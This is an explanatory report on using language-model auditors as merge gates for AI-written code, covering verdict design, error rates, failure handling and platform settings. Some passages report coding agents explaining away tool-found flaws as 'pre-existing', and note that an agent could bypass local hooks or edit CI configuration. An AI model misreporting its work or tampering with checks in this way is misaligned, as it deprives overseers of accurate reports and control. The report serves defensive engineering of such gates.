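# Using an LLM auditor to decide whether automated code changes may be merged

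## What is an LLM audit gate, and where does it sit between generated code and the main branch?

An LLM audit gate is a checkpoint where a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind Claude or ChatGPT, examines a proposed code change, and a fixed rule uses the model's judgement to decide whether the change may be merged. Merging adds the change to the main branch, the authoritative copy of the code in a team's shared repository, from which the team builds what its users run. Many changes now come from coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a developer's behalf, and the gate checks their output before it reaches the main branch.

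An LLM audit gate has two parts, the auditor and the gate itself. The auditor is a model with its instructions and tools. It examines a change that it is not writing itself and returns one of three verdicts: PASS for no problem that matters, WARN for a problem that does not forbid merging, or FAIL for one that does. The gate is ordinary software that uses this verdict and the results of other checks to allow or refuse the merge. In advisory mode, the auditor only comments, and a developer can ignore it. In blocking mode, its verdict can stop a merge. GitLab (2026), a company that hosts repositories and sells an AI reviewer, made the same distinction in an October product announcement, which said that comments do not decide whether a change can merge. GitLab was still planning to let its own model approve a change or request changes.

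Gates for code changes are much older than language models. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces their history from the formal inspection meetings Fagan introduced in 1976, through the web-based peer review GitHub popularised after 2008, to the automatic builds, tests and code scanners that became mandatory gates in the 2010s. Language models were then added as commenters, and some now block merges. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a model reviewer that had run on tens of thousands of the company's internal changes and stops a merge when it finds a serious problem.

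### The path of one change

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a coding agent for a page where customers can download their invoices, and the agent writes about 150 lines of code. The code takes an invoice number from the web address, fetches that invoice from the database and sends it back. It doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it, so anyone who changes the number can read other customers' invoices.

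The agent works on a branch separate from the main one and records its work there in snapshots called commits. Richardson (2026), in *GenAI-based development platform*, describes two of the checks that apply at this stage. One is a written checklist of tools that the agent must run before it commits, and the other is a pre-commit hook, a script that the version-control program Git runs before it accepts the commit. The checklist works only if the agent follows it, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often did not. It tended to explain away flaws that a tool had found as "pre-existing" or acceptable. The hook is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same result on the same input, whether or not the agent follows its instructions. Richardson left a detector of unused code out of the hook because the detector's output needs interpretation, which a hook cannot provide. The invoice page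 passes all these checks easily because it is tidy and contains no passwords.

Next the agent opens a pull request (called a merge request on GitLab), a proposed set of changes that needs approval to join the main branch. Reviewers see it as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Opening the request also starts continuous integration, a service that builds the program and runs its tests on another machine. The service repeats many of the earlier checks, so they still run if the agent bypasses a hook on its own machine. The agent could also edit the files that configure the service, which Richardson wants to prevent too.

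A successful build shows that the code follows the rules of its programming language and that its parts fit together, while a passing test shows that the program produced the expected results for the test's inputs. The invoice page passes both, but the agent wrote the test, which only logs in as a customer and downloads that customer's own invoice.

The next step is static analysis, in which a program inspects the code without running it and looks for predefined patterns. Kamalı and colleagues report that when Google built the scanner FindBugs into its review process, developers resolved more than 1,000 of the issues it flagged. But a scanner finds only the problems its rules cover. The database query on the invoice page is well formed and resists the usual attacks, so the scanner won't flag it unless someone has written a rule that accounts for who owns each invoice.

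In Cloudflare's LLM audit, software first removes files that would only add noise, such as generated dependency lists, and then measures what remains. A change of more than 100 lines goes to the full set of up to seven specialist reviewers. Each reviewer is a separate model session with narrow instructions on one subject, such as security, performance or documentation. The reviewers can open other files and search the codebase, and they report each problem as a finding with a severity. Another model, the coordinator, removes duplicates, drops findings that look speculative or wrong, rereads the source where it is unsure, and issues one overall decision. The security reviewer has instructions to flag authorisation bypasses in changed code. The invoice page contains one, so the reviewer may well report it, but this is not guaranteed.

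The gate is the last step. At Cloudflare, a single critical finding blocks the merge, a lone warning does not, and a human reviewer can force an approval either way. So the invoice page either goes back to the agent with a finding attached or lands in the main branch with the flaw still in it. Other teams arrange the steps differently, and many run the tests and the audit in parallel, but the gate has to wait for whichever results its rule requires.

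A compiler, test or scanner gives a repeatable result on a narrow question, so a pass is strong evidence on that question only. The LLM audit that follows these checks gives a fallible judgement on a broader question, such as whether the change is correct, safe and what the developer asked for, and it may not give the same judgement twice. Kamalı and colleagues list what the older automation left to people: architectural decisions, naming, clarity, whether a change meets its requirements, and its effects elsewhere in the system. Teams now consult a model on roughly these matters. The audit therefore seems most comparable to a colleague reading the diff, and seems a poor substitute for tests.

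### Two ways to be wrong

The auditor can misjudge a change, so a gate that relies on it can accept a bad change or reject a good one. A WARN verdict counts as acceptance here because it lets the change through.

| | The change is sound | The change is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **The gate allows the merge** (PASS or WARN) | Correct acceptance | **False acceptance** |
| **The gate refuses the merge** (FAIL) | **False rejection** | Correct rejection |

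Merging the invoice page without the ownership check would be a false acceptance. If the agent had included the check but the auditor rejected the change over a nonexistent syntax error, that would be a false rejection. The table covers only the auditor's final decision, not its reasoning. If the auditor rejects the faulty page because of the nonexistent syntax error and doesn't notice that the ownership check is missing, the result still counts as a correct rejection, although the agent will try to fix the wrong problem and resubmit.

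Some research papers use "false positive" in the opposite sense from security tools, which can mislead anyone comparing their figures. In a security tool, the positive result is an alarm, so a false positive is an alarm about sound code. Cloudflare uses the phrase this way, for findings that the coordinator should discard. In the papers that treat "this code is correct" as the positive result, a false positive is faulty code that the model accepted. A low false positive rate can therefore mean either that developers are rarely interrupted by false alarms or that the model rarely accepts faulty code, which is a security benefit. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

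An error rate also depends on which changes it is a share of. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1,000 changes reach a gate and 50 of them are faulty. The gate wrongly accepts 10 of the 50 faulty changes, a false acceptance rate of 20%, and wrongly refuses 95 of the 950 sound ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. It refuses 135 changes in all, so about 70% of the refusals developers see are wrong. Only about 1% of the changes it accepts are faulty, mostly because most changes were sound to begin with.

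False rejections are also easier to notice than false acceptances. A developer whose sound change fails the gate knows within minutes and will probably complain, but a false acceptance can go unnoticed in the main branch until a customer tries someone else's invoice number. A team that tunes its gate based on complaints will therefore hear almost entirely about false rejections.

### Why teams want one

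The main reason for an audit gate is the volume of AI-generated code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reports in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of the company's new code in April 2026 was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts Google's share at 25% in October 2024.

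Anthropic gave a newer, higher figure in the filing for its stock-market listing, attributing more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026 to Claude, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a "contribution", and that Anthropic acknowledges that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. The 80% and the 90% may therefore not measure the same thing, and neither exactly matches Google's measure of "new code". Both companies also sell coding models, and neither is typical. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States on GitHub.

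The most detailed account of how generated code affects review comes from a single company, a mid-sized seller of business software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by the end of the study, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers' preferred estimate of AI's contribution is a 1.46-fold increase. Total pull request volume grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

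The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the period, the company began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which is effectively an LLM audit gate.

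The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier merge) declined slightly. These results are mildly reassuring about quality, but the researchers warn that the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become lenient or automated, because the review that determines the rate has changed. Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge, but they miss defects that nobody has noticed or that somebody fixed in a later change. He and colleagues claim only evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The study also had no comparison group without AI review, so it cannot show that the model reviewers caught what the absent human reviewers would have caught.

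The company had unusually generous AI budgets, and the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound. Milder versions of the pattern appear elsewhere. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 software firms. After those firms introduced coding agents, merge requests rose by 23% and the average time from submission to merge rose by 49%. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used some AI tool for review, but agents left only 23.3% of the review comments. Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), most of them AI developers, human comments per thousand lines of code have fallen since early 2024 for both AI-written and other pull requests. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though comment counts can't prove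 it.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

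## What do the verdicts mean, and how does a verdict become a merge decision?

The auditor first reports its findings. Then the auditor, or a program that reads the findings, reduces them to a verdict of PASS, WARN or FAIL. The gate combines that verdict with the team's other checks to decide whether to allow the merge.

The auditor's verdict and the merge decision can differ. A gate in advisory mode lets a change through after a FAIL, and a gate in blocking mode can refuse a change that received a PASS because the change's tests never ran. If a team uses one word, such as "blocked", for all of these outcomes, a developer can't tell whether the auditor found a fault, whether the fault is real, or whether the merge button is disabled.

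### Refusing a change without a FAIL

SHIP_GATE_DENIED is a label for the gate's decision. It appears to have no public specification, so anyone who finds it in a log should look for its definition in that team's own gate code. In this report it means a refusal by the gate for any reason, a meaning inferred from the words and from how comparable tools behave. Those tools also use their own labels. For example, Tessl's *Ship Gate*, a published pre-release checklist, marks each check PASS, FAIL or SKIP and then sorts the results into CRITICAL, HIGH and ADVISORY.

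On this reading, a gate can deny a change in which the auditor found nothing wrong. CodeRabbit's *Request changes workflow* describes an optional setting that withholds CodeRabbit's approval while a required review thread is unresolved or CodeRabbit has not reviewed the newest commit. JFrog's AppTrust, which controls which software versions advance towards release, compares the evidence on file for a version with a list of policies. One of JFrog's example policies requires a provenance record, which shows where and how the version was built, so a version without that record would violate the policy however good its code was.

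A refusal should include its reason, because the developer's next step depends on it. Agents Shipgate, an open-source gate that doesn't call a language model, checks changes to what an AI agent can do, such as issue refunds. It distinguishes `blocked` from `insufficient_evidence`. After `blocked`, the developer has to fix the problem or remove the risky capability. After `insufficient_evidence`, which according to the documentation does not prove the agent unsafe, the developer has to supply clearer descriptions of the agent's tools and run the check again. Given only `SHIP_GATE_DENIED`, a developer whose change lacked evidence would look for a bug that might not exist.

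A refusal also needs something to enforce it. The gate program ends with an exit code, a number that is zero for success. The continuous integration service reports any other number as a failed check, and the hosting platform disables the merge button if an administrator has listed that check as required, a setting that GitHub calls branch protection. If any of these steps is missing, the refusal does not block the merge. In a demonstration that comes with Agents Shipgate, a customer-support agent has a refund tool with no approval policy and no evidence of protection against issuing the same refund twice. The report gives the decision as "blocked", but the program runs in advisory mode and exits with zero, so the check succeeds. Qodex's *Check Run and merge gating*, the manual of another AI reviewer, tells teams to change two settings for the same reason, one that lets the reviewer fail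 its check and another that makes GitHub require that check.

### What each verdict asserts

| Verdict | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **PASS** | The auditor found no problem that matters under its instructions | Whether the code is correct, and whether the auditor looked everywhere |
| **WARN** | The auditor found a problem that does not forbid merging | Whether anyone will deal with it |
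| **FAIL** | The auditor found a problem that forbids merging | Whether the problem is real, and whether it is the only one |

A PASS is a weaker claim than "this change is correct", and how much weaker depends partly on the reviewer's instructions. Cloudflare tells its security reviewer to ignore theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions, suggestions for extra defences where the main ones are adequate, and issues in old code that the change does not affect. A change could raise all of these and still pass. By default, Anthropic's Code Review, a service in which several Claude agents examine a pull request, looks for bugs that would break production and not for missing tests. In *ship*, a published set of instructions for taking an approved plan from code to commit with AI agents, a PASS from the code reviewer means that no critical or major findings remain, though minor ones may.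 These exclusions are reasonable, because developers stop reading a reviewer that reports everything, but a developer who sees only the word PASS won't know what was excluded.

A verdict also depends on the project's written rules, so the same code could get a PASS in one repository and a FAIL in another. Agent Workflow Kit's *Verification gates*, the manual of a small project that supplies specialised reviewers for coding agents, explains how one of its reviewers might pass bad work for this reason. The architecture reviewer compares a change with the project's architecture document. If that document doesn't require the project to keep each customer's data separate, the reviewer can't treat a database query that mixes customers' data as a blocking fault.

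The manual also warns against carrying a PASS from one subject to another. A passing test suite doesn't show that an endpoint checks who owns the data, and a clean architecture review doesn't show that a database change won't lock a busy table. The invoice page from the previous section passed its tests, although its code checked only that users had logged in, not what they were allowed to see. Agent Workflow Kit calls this kind of flaw the most common blocking finding in AI-written interfaces, but gives no count to support that.

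WARN is the hardest verdict to keep meaningful because at the gate it often behaves exactly like PASS. ai-slop-gate's *Canonical Architecture*, which documents an open-source gate, lists three decisions (allow, advisory and blocking) and gives the first two the same exit code, zero. The continuous integration service therefore handles them identically, and the only difference is a comment that somebody may or may not read. Augment Code's *Claude Code Review How It Works* gives an example of how this can let a bug through. A reviewer correctly flags a crash three files away from the diff, but the check ends as neutral, the author moves on, and the same bug appears months later in another service. The example is an illustration without measurements, from a company that sells its own coding tools, but the mechanism is plausible.

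Some tools also use "warning" to describe a setting rather than the severity of a problem. In CodeRabbit's *Pre-Merge Checks*, an administrator sets each check to "off", "warning" or "error". A Warning in the results means that a check failed in a mode that doesn't block, so the problem could be trivial or severe. At its most lenient level, *ship* goes further and changes a security review's verdict from BLOCKED to PASS_WITH_NOTES. It logs the original and effective verdicts in separate fields, which seems right because someone reading the log later can still see that the reviewer objected.

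A WARN verdict keeps its meaning when someone has to respond to it. GitHub's *Catch issues before merge* describes a gate with an adjustable threshold. When it is set to "Warning and above", a developer must fix or dismiss every warning before merging but can leave lesser notes unresolved. Agent Workflow Kit labels its middle severity "needs decision" and has the developer either revert the deviation or change the written rule and record the trade-off. Developers can still fall into dismissing warnings out of habit, but each dismissal leaves a record of who made it.

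### Cloudflare's published rubric

Cloudflare has published the most complete public account of how a working gate gets from findings to a merge. Its reviewers give every finding one of three severities:

- **critical**: it will cause an outage, or an attacker could exploit it
- **warning**: a measurable regression or a concrete risk
- **suggestion**: an improvement worth considering

The coordinator model then reaches one of four decisions, and each decision triggers an action in GitLab.

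| Condition | Decision | Action in GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Every reviewer is satisfied, or only trivial suggestions remain | `approved` | Approve |
| Only findings of suggestion severity | `approved_with_comments` | Approve |
| Some warnings, but no production risk | `approved_with_comments` | Approve |
| Multiple warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | `minor_issues` | Withdraw the bot's earlier approval |
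| Any critical finding, or a risk to production safety | `significant_concerns` | Request changes, which blocks the merge |

Cloudflare says the bias is "explicitly toward approval", and three of the five conditions do end in approval, while only one ends in a block. The remaining condition leads to `minor_issues`, which removes the bot's approval without requesting changes, so whether the merge has to wait presumably depends on which approvals the project requires.

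These decisions map only partly onto PASS, WARN and FAIL. `approved` is a PASS and `significant_concerns` is a FAIL, but `approved_with_comments` covers both a change with a few suggestions, which is a PASS, and a change with real warnings, which is a WARN. Counting that decision in a log therefore doesn't show how many approved changes carried a concrete risk.

From 10 March to 9 April 2026, the company's seven specialist reviewers produced a total of about 7,400 critical findings, 57,500 warnings and 80,200 suggestions. Much depends on how warnings are treated, because they were almost eight times as common as critical findings, which block automatically. The post doesn't report how many warnings were fixed, so we can't tell whether approving with comments works. The number of critical findings also isn't the number of blocked changes, because the system repeats an unfixed finding each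 time it reviews a new version.

About 87% of Cloudflare's critical findings came from the code quality reviewer. Cloudflare says the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but its table gives the code quality reviewer 8.6%. Either the text is mistaken or the two figures measure different things. Either way, a team that copies this rubric should probably expect most of its automatic blocks to concern ordinary bugs.

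### Who computes the verdict, the model or the policy?

Parts of Cloudflare's rubric require judgement. For example, the coordinator model has to decide whether several warnings "suggest a risk pattern". The model therefore chooses the verdict within the rubric's limits, and software carries it out.

In the alternative design, the model only reports findings, and ordinary code computes the result. The check in Anthropic's Code Review always ends as neutral, so it can't block a merge by itself, but it publishes machine-readable counts of findings, such as two important, one minor and none that predate the change. A team can write a script that reads those counts and refuses the merge if there are any important findings. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* presents this as an option for platform engineers and keeps approval by a human code owner as the normal requirement. Qodex has a built-in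 rule that, once a team turns on blocking, fails the check if a verified finding reaches the team's chosen severity, which is critical by default.

| Tool | What the model produces | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Findings, then a verdict | The coordinator model, under a rubric |
| CodeRabbit pre-merge checks | For custom checks, whether the change meets a written instruction | The mode an administrator set for the check |
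| Anthropic Code Review | Findings with severities | Nothing, unless the team adds its own script |
| Qodex | Findings, verified or not | A severity threshold in a settings file |
| ai-slop-gate | Observations with a severity and a confidence score | Policy code that reads a rules file |

Policy code is attractive because it always gives the same decision for the same findings. A team can read the rule, test it on made-up findings, and tighten it without rewriting a prompt, which could change other decisions too. A developer who disputes a refusal can challenge a specific finding or line of policy. If a model gives the verdict directly, the developer may have only the model's explanation to go on, and that explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

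*ship* contains a detailed decision matrix that combines the results of a code review, the tests, a quality check and a security review. If the code review returns FAIL, for example, the work stops whatever the other results are. But the matrix isn't policy code, because the coordinator that applies it is a language model following written instructions. The matrix therefore has the same weakness as the pre-commit checklist in the previous section, which worked only when the agent obeyed it.

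*Pure Prompt vs Cognitive Runtime for PR Review*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, describes a small experiment that tested two designs on eight invented changes under three increasingly strict policies, for 24 runs per design. In one design, a single prompt gave the model the change and the policy and asked it to approve, block or escalate to a person. In the other, the model summarised the change and extracted its risks, fixed code classified the risk and applied the policy, and the model then chose among a limited set of outcomes. The single prompt agreed with the expected answer in 71% of runs and the structured design in 79%, a difference of two runs. The designs differed more in the kind of error they made. The single prompt approved five changes that it should have blocked or escalated, while the structured design made no such approvals.

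In one of those five cases, the change altered a single line in the core router of a production system, and the model approved it as a trivial typo fix. The structured design escalated it because fixed code recognised the file as critical. This is a believable account of how a reassuring description can sway a model, but it is weak evidence. The post promotes the framework it tests, and the test used cases written for the purpose, one small and now old model (GPT-4o mini) and one random seed. The structured design detected known vulnerabilities by matching text, which works well on examples that contain that text. The post also didn't test the rules without a model, so nobody can tell how much the model contributed, as a commentary by GPT-5.5 under the post points out.

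Even when policy code makes the merge decision, it still relies on the model's judgement through the severity label. If the rule is "refuse on any critical finding", the merge depends on whether the model labels a finding "critical" or "warning". Anthropic lets a team redefine the top severity level in REVIEW.md, a file of plain-language instructions, and suggests that a prototype might need a much narrower definition than production code. This is useful, but it makes the file part of the merge policy, and the model interprets that file afresh on every review.

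The best argument for letting the model choose the verdict is that counting labels discards information. A script that only counts warnings treats three about spelling in error messages the same as three about one overloaded database, while a model can distinguish them. A reasonable compromise is to have the model record which warnings are related, and use fixed code to compute the verdict from that record.

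### A decision rule in pseudocode

The auditor gives each finding a severity and assigns it a risk, such as "overload" or "data exposure", from a short fixed list. Code then applies the rule below to these labels to decide whether the change may be merged. The rule assumes that the audit finished, since a missing verdict raises separate problems.

```
verdict(findings):
    if any finding is critical:                  return FAIL
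    if 3 or more warnings name the same risk:    return FAIL
    if any finding is a warning:                 return WARN
    return PASS

decision(verdict, findings, checks):
    if a required check is missing or failed:    return SHIP_GATE_DENIED ("checks")
    if verdict is FAIL:                          return SHIP_GATE_DENIED ("audit")
    if any warning has no reply:                 return SHIP_GATE_DENIED ("reply needed")
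    return MERGE_ALLOWED
```

The threshold of three is arbitrary, and a team would have to choose its own. The required checks might be the build, the tests and a scan for known vulnerabilities.

Suppose three versions of the invoice page all pass their checks. The first has the ownership check but loads all of a customer's invoices to show one, and the auditor reports a single **warning** about speed. The verdict is WARN, and the gate blocks the merge with the reason "reply needed". The author replies that no customer has more than 50 invoices and that a fix will follow next week. The gate then allows the merge, although the verdict is still WARN. Cloudflare's rubric would have approved this version at once.

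The second version has three related warnings. The database query has no time limit, a customer can request any number of downloads, and the page retries failed queries without pausing. Each might be tolerable alone, but together they could bring the database down. The auditor labels all three "overload", so the verdict is FAIL and the gate blocks the merge. Under Cloudflare's rubric, the verdict would probably be the more lenient `minor_issues`. The rule's weakness is that it depends on how the auditor names the risks. If the auditor labels the three warnings as different risks, the rule returns WARN and the change can merge after three replies.

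The third version has no ownership check, so the auditor reports one **critical finding** and returns a FAIL verdict. The gate blocks the merge, and a reply from the author can't unblock it. Either the code has to change or someone with the authority to override the gate has to do so.

### Adding an "unverified" outcome

PASS, WARN and FAIL are meant for cases where the auditor could check what it needed to. Suppose a fourth version of the page has no ownership check because, according to its description, a shared database library already restricts every query to the logged-in customer. The library is in another repository that the auditor can't open. The page is safe if the description is true, but otherwise it exposes every invoice. FAIL might reject a sound change. PASS would be worse, because it would report as clean something that nobody had checked. The auditor should report the claim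 as unverified.

Existing tools differ on whether an unverified or inconclusive result should block a merge. In Qodex, an unverified finding never fails the check, on the grounds that blocking on unconfirmed bugs "would destroy trust faster than missing a bug". CodeRabbit marks a check Inconclusive when its instructions are unclear or there is too little information, and this status doesn't block either. In *ship*, a dependency audit that finds no suitable scanner returns INCOMPLETE, and the work continues even at the strictest level. But Agents Shipgate users are told not to merge automatically when the evidence is insufficient.

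Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate two kinds of doubt. Qodex is dealing with suspicions, where the model thinks there may be a bug but can't confirm it. Models can produce many of these, so blocking on each one would stop many sound changes. With the invoice page, the doubt is about an assurance the team depends on, which nobody has established. An unconfirmed suspicion may be a false alarm, but if a change merges without an assurance the team requires, the requirement has had no effect. On this view, *ship* is too lenient, because a missing scanner is a reason to wait if the team requires a scan for vulnerable dependencies.

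The revised rule therefore requires the team to write, in advance, a short list of claims that must hold, such as "Only the customer can read their own data." The auditor reports whether each claim is true, false or unverified, and cites its evidence.

```
verdict(findings, claims):
    if any finding is critical:                  return FAIL
    if any required claim is false:              return FAIL
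    if 3 or more warnings name the same risk:    return FAIL
    if any required claim is unverified:         return UNVERIFIED
    if any finding is a warning:                 return WARN
    return PASS

added to decision(), after the line for FAIL:
    if verdict is UNVERIFIED:                    return SHIP_GATE_DENIED ("evidence needed")
```

FAIL takes precedence over UNVERIFIED because a known fault needs fixing whatever else is uncertain. The code must also count a claim as unverified if the auditor leaves it out of its report. Otherwise, an audit that omitted ownership would produce the same PASS as one that checked it.

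The new outcome does not change the results for the second and third versions of the page. The version with one warning keeps its WARN if the ownership check is visible to the auditor in the code. The result for the fourth version changes most. It has no findings, so under the first rule it would have received a PASS and merged without comment. Now the gate blocks it and requires evidence, such as a test that logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice, or a statement from someone who can read the library.

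Each required claim can delay sound work, and a long list would produce refusals that developers learn to get around. One way to limit this problem is to demand evidence only where an error would be serious. gzkit's *gz validate* documents a command that works this way. The command checks whether a written statement such as "tests pass" cites a receipt (a stored record of the check that ran), and whether that receipt exists, records a success and comes from the right kind of check. For work in the "heavy" category, a bad citation stops the process. For a light feature that doesn't affect security, it only triggers a warning, and the tool records the statement as narrative, not as evidence.

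## What happens when the audit does not finish, the change is revised or a person overrides the gate?

The decision rule in the previous section needs a list of findings, so it works only if the audit finishes. But the audit job may never start, or the model provider's service may be down. The change may not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The job may also run out of time before the model finishes. Even if the model returns an answer, it may be cut off at the output limit or be in a format that the gate's software can't read.

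When the auditor returns no valid verdict, a gate that fails open lets the change through, and a gate that fails closed holds it. Both policies have drawbacks, which depend on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| The audit ran out of time | Large changes probably take longest, so they are the likeliest to merge unread | A sound change waits for another run |
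| The provider is down | Every change merges unaudited until the service returns | Nobody can merge, even to repair a live fault |
| The output is incomplete or unreadable | The missing text may have held a critical finding | The team pays for another run |
| The change exceeds the context window | An author can escape the audit by making a change bigger | Another run won't help, so the author has to split the change |
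| The job did not start | A configuration mistake can turn the audit off without anyone noticing | A change that needs no audit may wait for a result that never comes |

Some of these gaps affected pull requests that a team would want audited. According to GitHub (2026), until August 2026 its Copilot reviewer did not cover very large pull requests, or automatic review requests on pull requests that bots had opened. Bot-opened pull requests include those from GitHub's own coding agent, and automatic review of them still depends on an organisation-wide setting.

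Mercede, in *The Authority Gate, Made Runnable*, argues for failing closed. His best example is a reviewer that returns "needs fixes" with findings that name no file or line. A tool that looks only for findings it can act on reports the change as clean, whereas his own gate, which the essay promotes, stops on the contradiction. Stopping seems right, because the auditor may well have found something and a rerun is often cheap. Cloudflare's average review costs $1.19, though one by Anthropic's Code Review averages $15 to $25. Mercede gives no figures on how often reviewers contradict themselves or how many sound changes his rule delays.

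Failing closed can also stop work for reasons unrelated to the model. Bernstein's *Merge-gate stack*, which documents the merge rules of a project for running coding agents, warns that a required check that never reports a result blocks every merge to the main branch. This can happen when somebody renames a test job and the rule still waits for the old name. A user on the forum of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, reports a similar problem in *Allow Bugbot to pass GitHub merge queue*. The user's team has a merge queue, which tests waiting changes together before merging them. After the team required a check from Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, every run in the queue got stuck waiting for it.

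A team can set different policies for different changes, as gzkit does with its heavy and light categories. But the author of a change shouldn't be able to choose the more lenient policy. gzkit classifies each piece of work by checking the files it may touch against a register of security-sensitive paths. The author can raise the classification but not lower it, and the command fails closed if the register is missing. Under such a policy, the invoice page would wait for its audit, while a spelling correction could merge with a warning.

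### Which results allow a merge

The hosting platform receives only the status of a check, which doesn't show whether the audit was thorough. GitHub's *About protected branches* gives three statuses that satisfy a required check, and GitHub's *Status checks* lists the other possible results.

| Result of a required check on GitHub | Does it allow the merge? |
|---|---|
| `success` | Yes |
| `neutral` | Yes |
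| `skipped` | Yes |
| `failure` | No |
| `timed_out` | No |
| `cancelled`, `stale` or `action_required` | No |
| No result yet | No |

A timeout blocks the merge only if GitHub receives it as a timeout or a failure. If the audit script catches the error, prints a message and exits with zero, GitHub records a success.

A skipped audit can be mistaken for a passed one. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a required check stays pending and blocks the merge if GitHub skips the whole workflow (the file of automated jobs), for example because of a filter on file paths. But if the workflow runs and a condition skips one job inside it, that job reports "Success". GitHub also skips a job that depends on a failed job, and the skipped job may not block the merge. So if the audit depends on a job that prepares the diff, and only the audit is a required check, the change can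 merge without being audited when the preparation fails. GitHub recommends adding the condition `always()` to the dependent job so that it runs anyway. The audit job must then report a failure when its input is missing.

GitLab handles skipping more strictly. Its *Auto-merge* page explains that the setting "Pipelines must succeed" blocks a merge request whose pipeline (its set of automated jobs) is missing or skipped, unless the team also ticks "Skipped pipelines are considered successful". GitLab tightened the setting in response to complaints such as the tracker issue *"Pipelines must succeed" checkbox is ignored if CI is skipped*, which describes how developers could get round it by skipping the pipeline.

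GitLab is more lenient with a reviewer that runs as an outside service. According to GitLab's *External status checks*, a failed external check does not block a merge by default. A check also fails if the service does not respond within two minutes. Cloudflare's median review takes 3 minutes and 39 seconds, so an auditor that slow would usually be marked as failed before it finished, although the service can set the status later. Cloudflare avoids this by running its reviewer as a job inside the pipeline.

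Most of the vendors' own checks cannot block a merge until a team changes a setting, and some never can. Anthropic's check ends as neutral even when its title is "Code review failed" or "Code review timed out". If the organisation has reached its monthly spending cap, the service skips the review and posts a comment. Cursor's *Bugbot* gives a neutral result when the reviewer found problems, when a newer commit cancelled the run, and when the reviewer had an internal error. Requiring the check therefore doesn't stop a change with known bugs. Where the option is available, a team can make unresolved findings fail the check, but the manual still lists internal errors as neutral, so the gate would still let a change through if the reviewer crashed.

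By contrast, a gate that requires approval stays closed when its reviewer crashes, because no approval is given. GitHub explains that Copilot leaves only a comment by default, which does not count towards required approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option that lets Copilot's approval count if an administrator enables it. If the rule requires that approval and Copilot is down, the change waits until a person approves it.

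### Cloudflare's limits and fallbacks

Cloudflare has put most of its effort into making missing verdicts rare. Each specialist reviewer has five minutes, except the code quality reviewer, which reads more files and has ten. After 25 minutes the system aborts every reviewer still running. It also ends any session that has produced no output for 60 seconds, which catches sessions that crash at the start. In the month for which Cloudflare published figures, 99% of reviews took no longer than 10 minutes and 21 seconds. Early on, engineers caused some of the missing verdicts by cancelling jobs that had been silent for so long that they seemed to have hung. Cloudflare almost eliminated these cancellations by showing a message every 30 seconds saying that the model was thinking.

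If a model reaches its output limit mid-sentence, the system retries if at least two minutes of the overall time remain. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to the previous generation of the same family, for example from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6, but goes no further back. After two minutes, it sends the newer model a single request to test whether it has recovered.

Only rate limits and temporary outages trigger this switch. Rejected credentials don't trigger it because another model won't fix them, and oversized changes don't because the older model has the same limit. Aborted runs and badly structured output don't trigger it either. The coordinator has its own fallback, which restarts it with a different model after a similar temporary error.

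Cloudflare doesn't say whether a merge request can proceed after the last model in the chain fails, or whether the coordinator may approve a change when one specialist has timed out. If the security reviewer times out on the invoice page and the others find nothing, the completed reviews will show no problems even though none of them checked for security flaws. The system also continues without a team's template of review instructions if it can't fetch the file, so an audit can finish normally with some of its rules missing. A gate should record which reviewers finished, which model each one used and which instructions each one received. If a required reviewer didn't finish, the gate should treat the audit as having no verdict.

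### One verdict, one commit

Even a complete audit covers only the code that the auditor read. Suppose the auditor passes a version of the invoice page that checks who owns each invoice. An hour later, the coding agent tidies the file and deletes the check because it looks redundant. If the PASS applies to the whole pull request, the new version merges without an audit. An attacker could also exploit this by waiting for approval and adding dangerous code just before the merge, as OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, describes in its guidance *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*.

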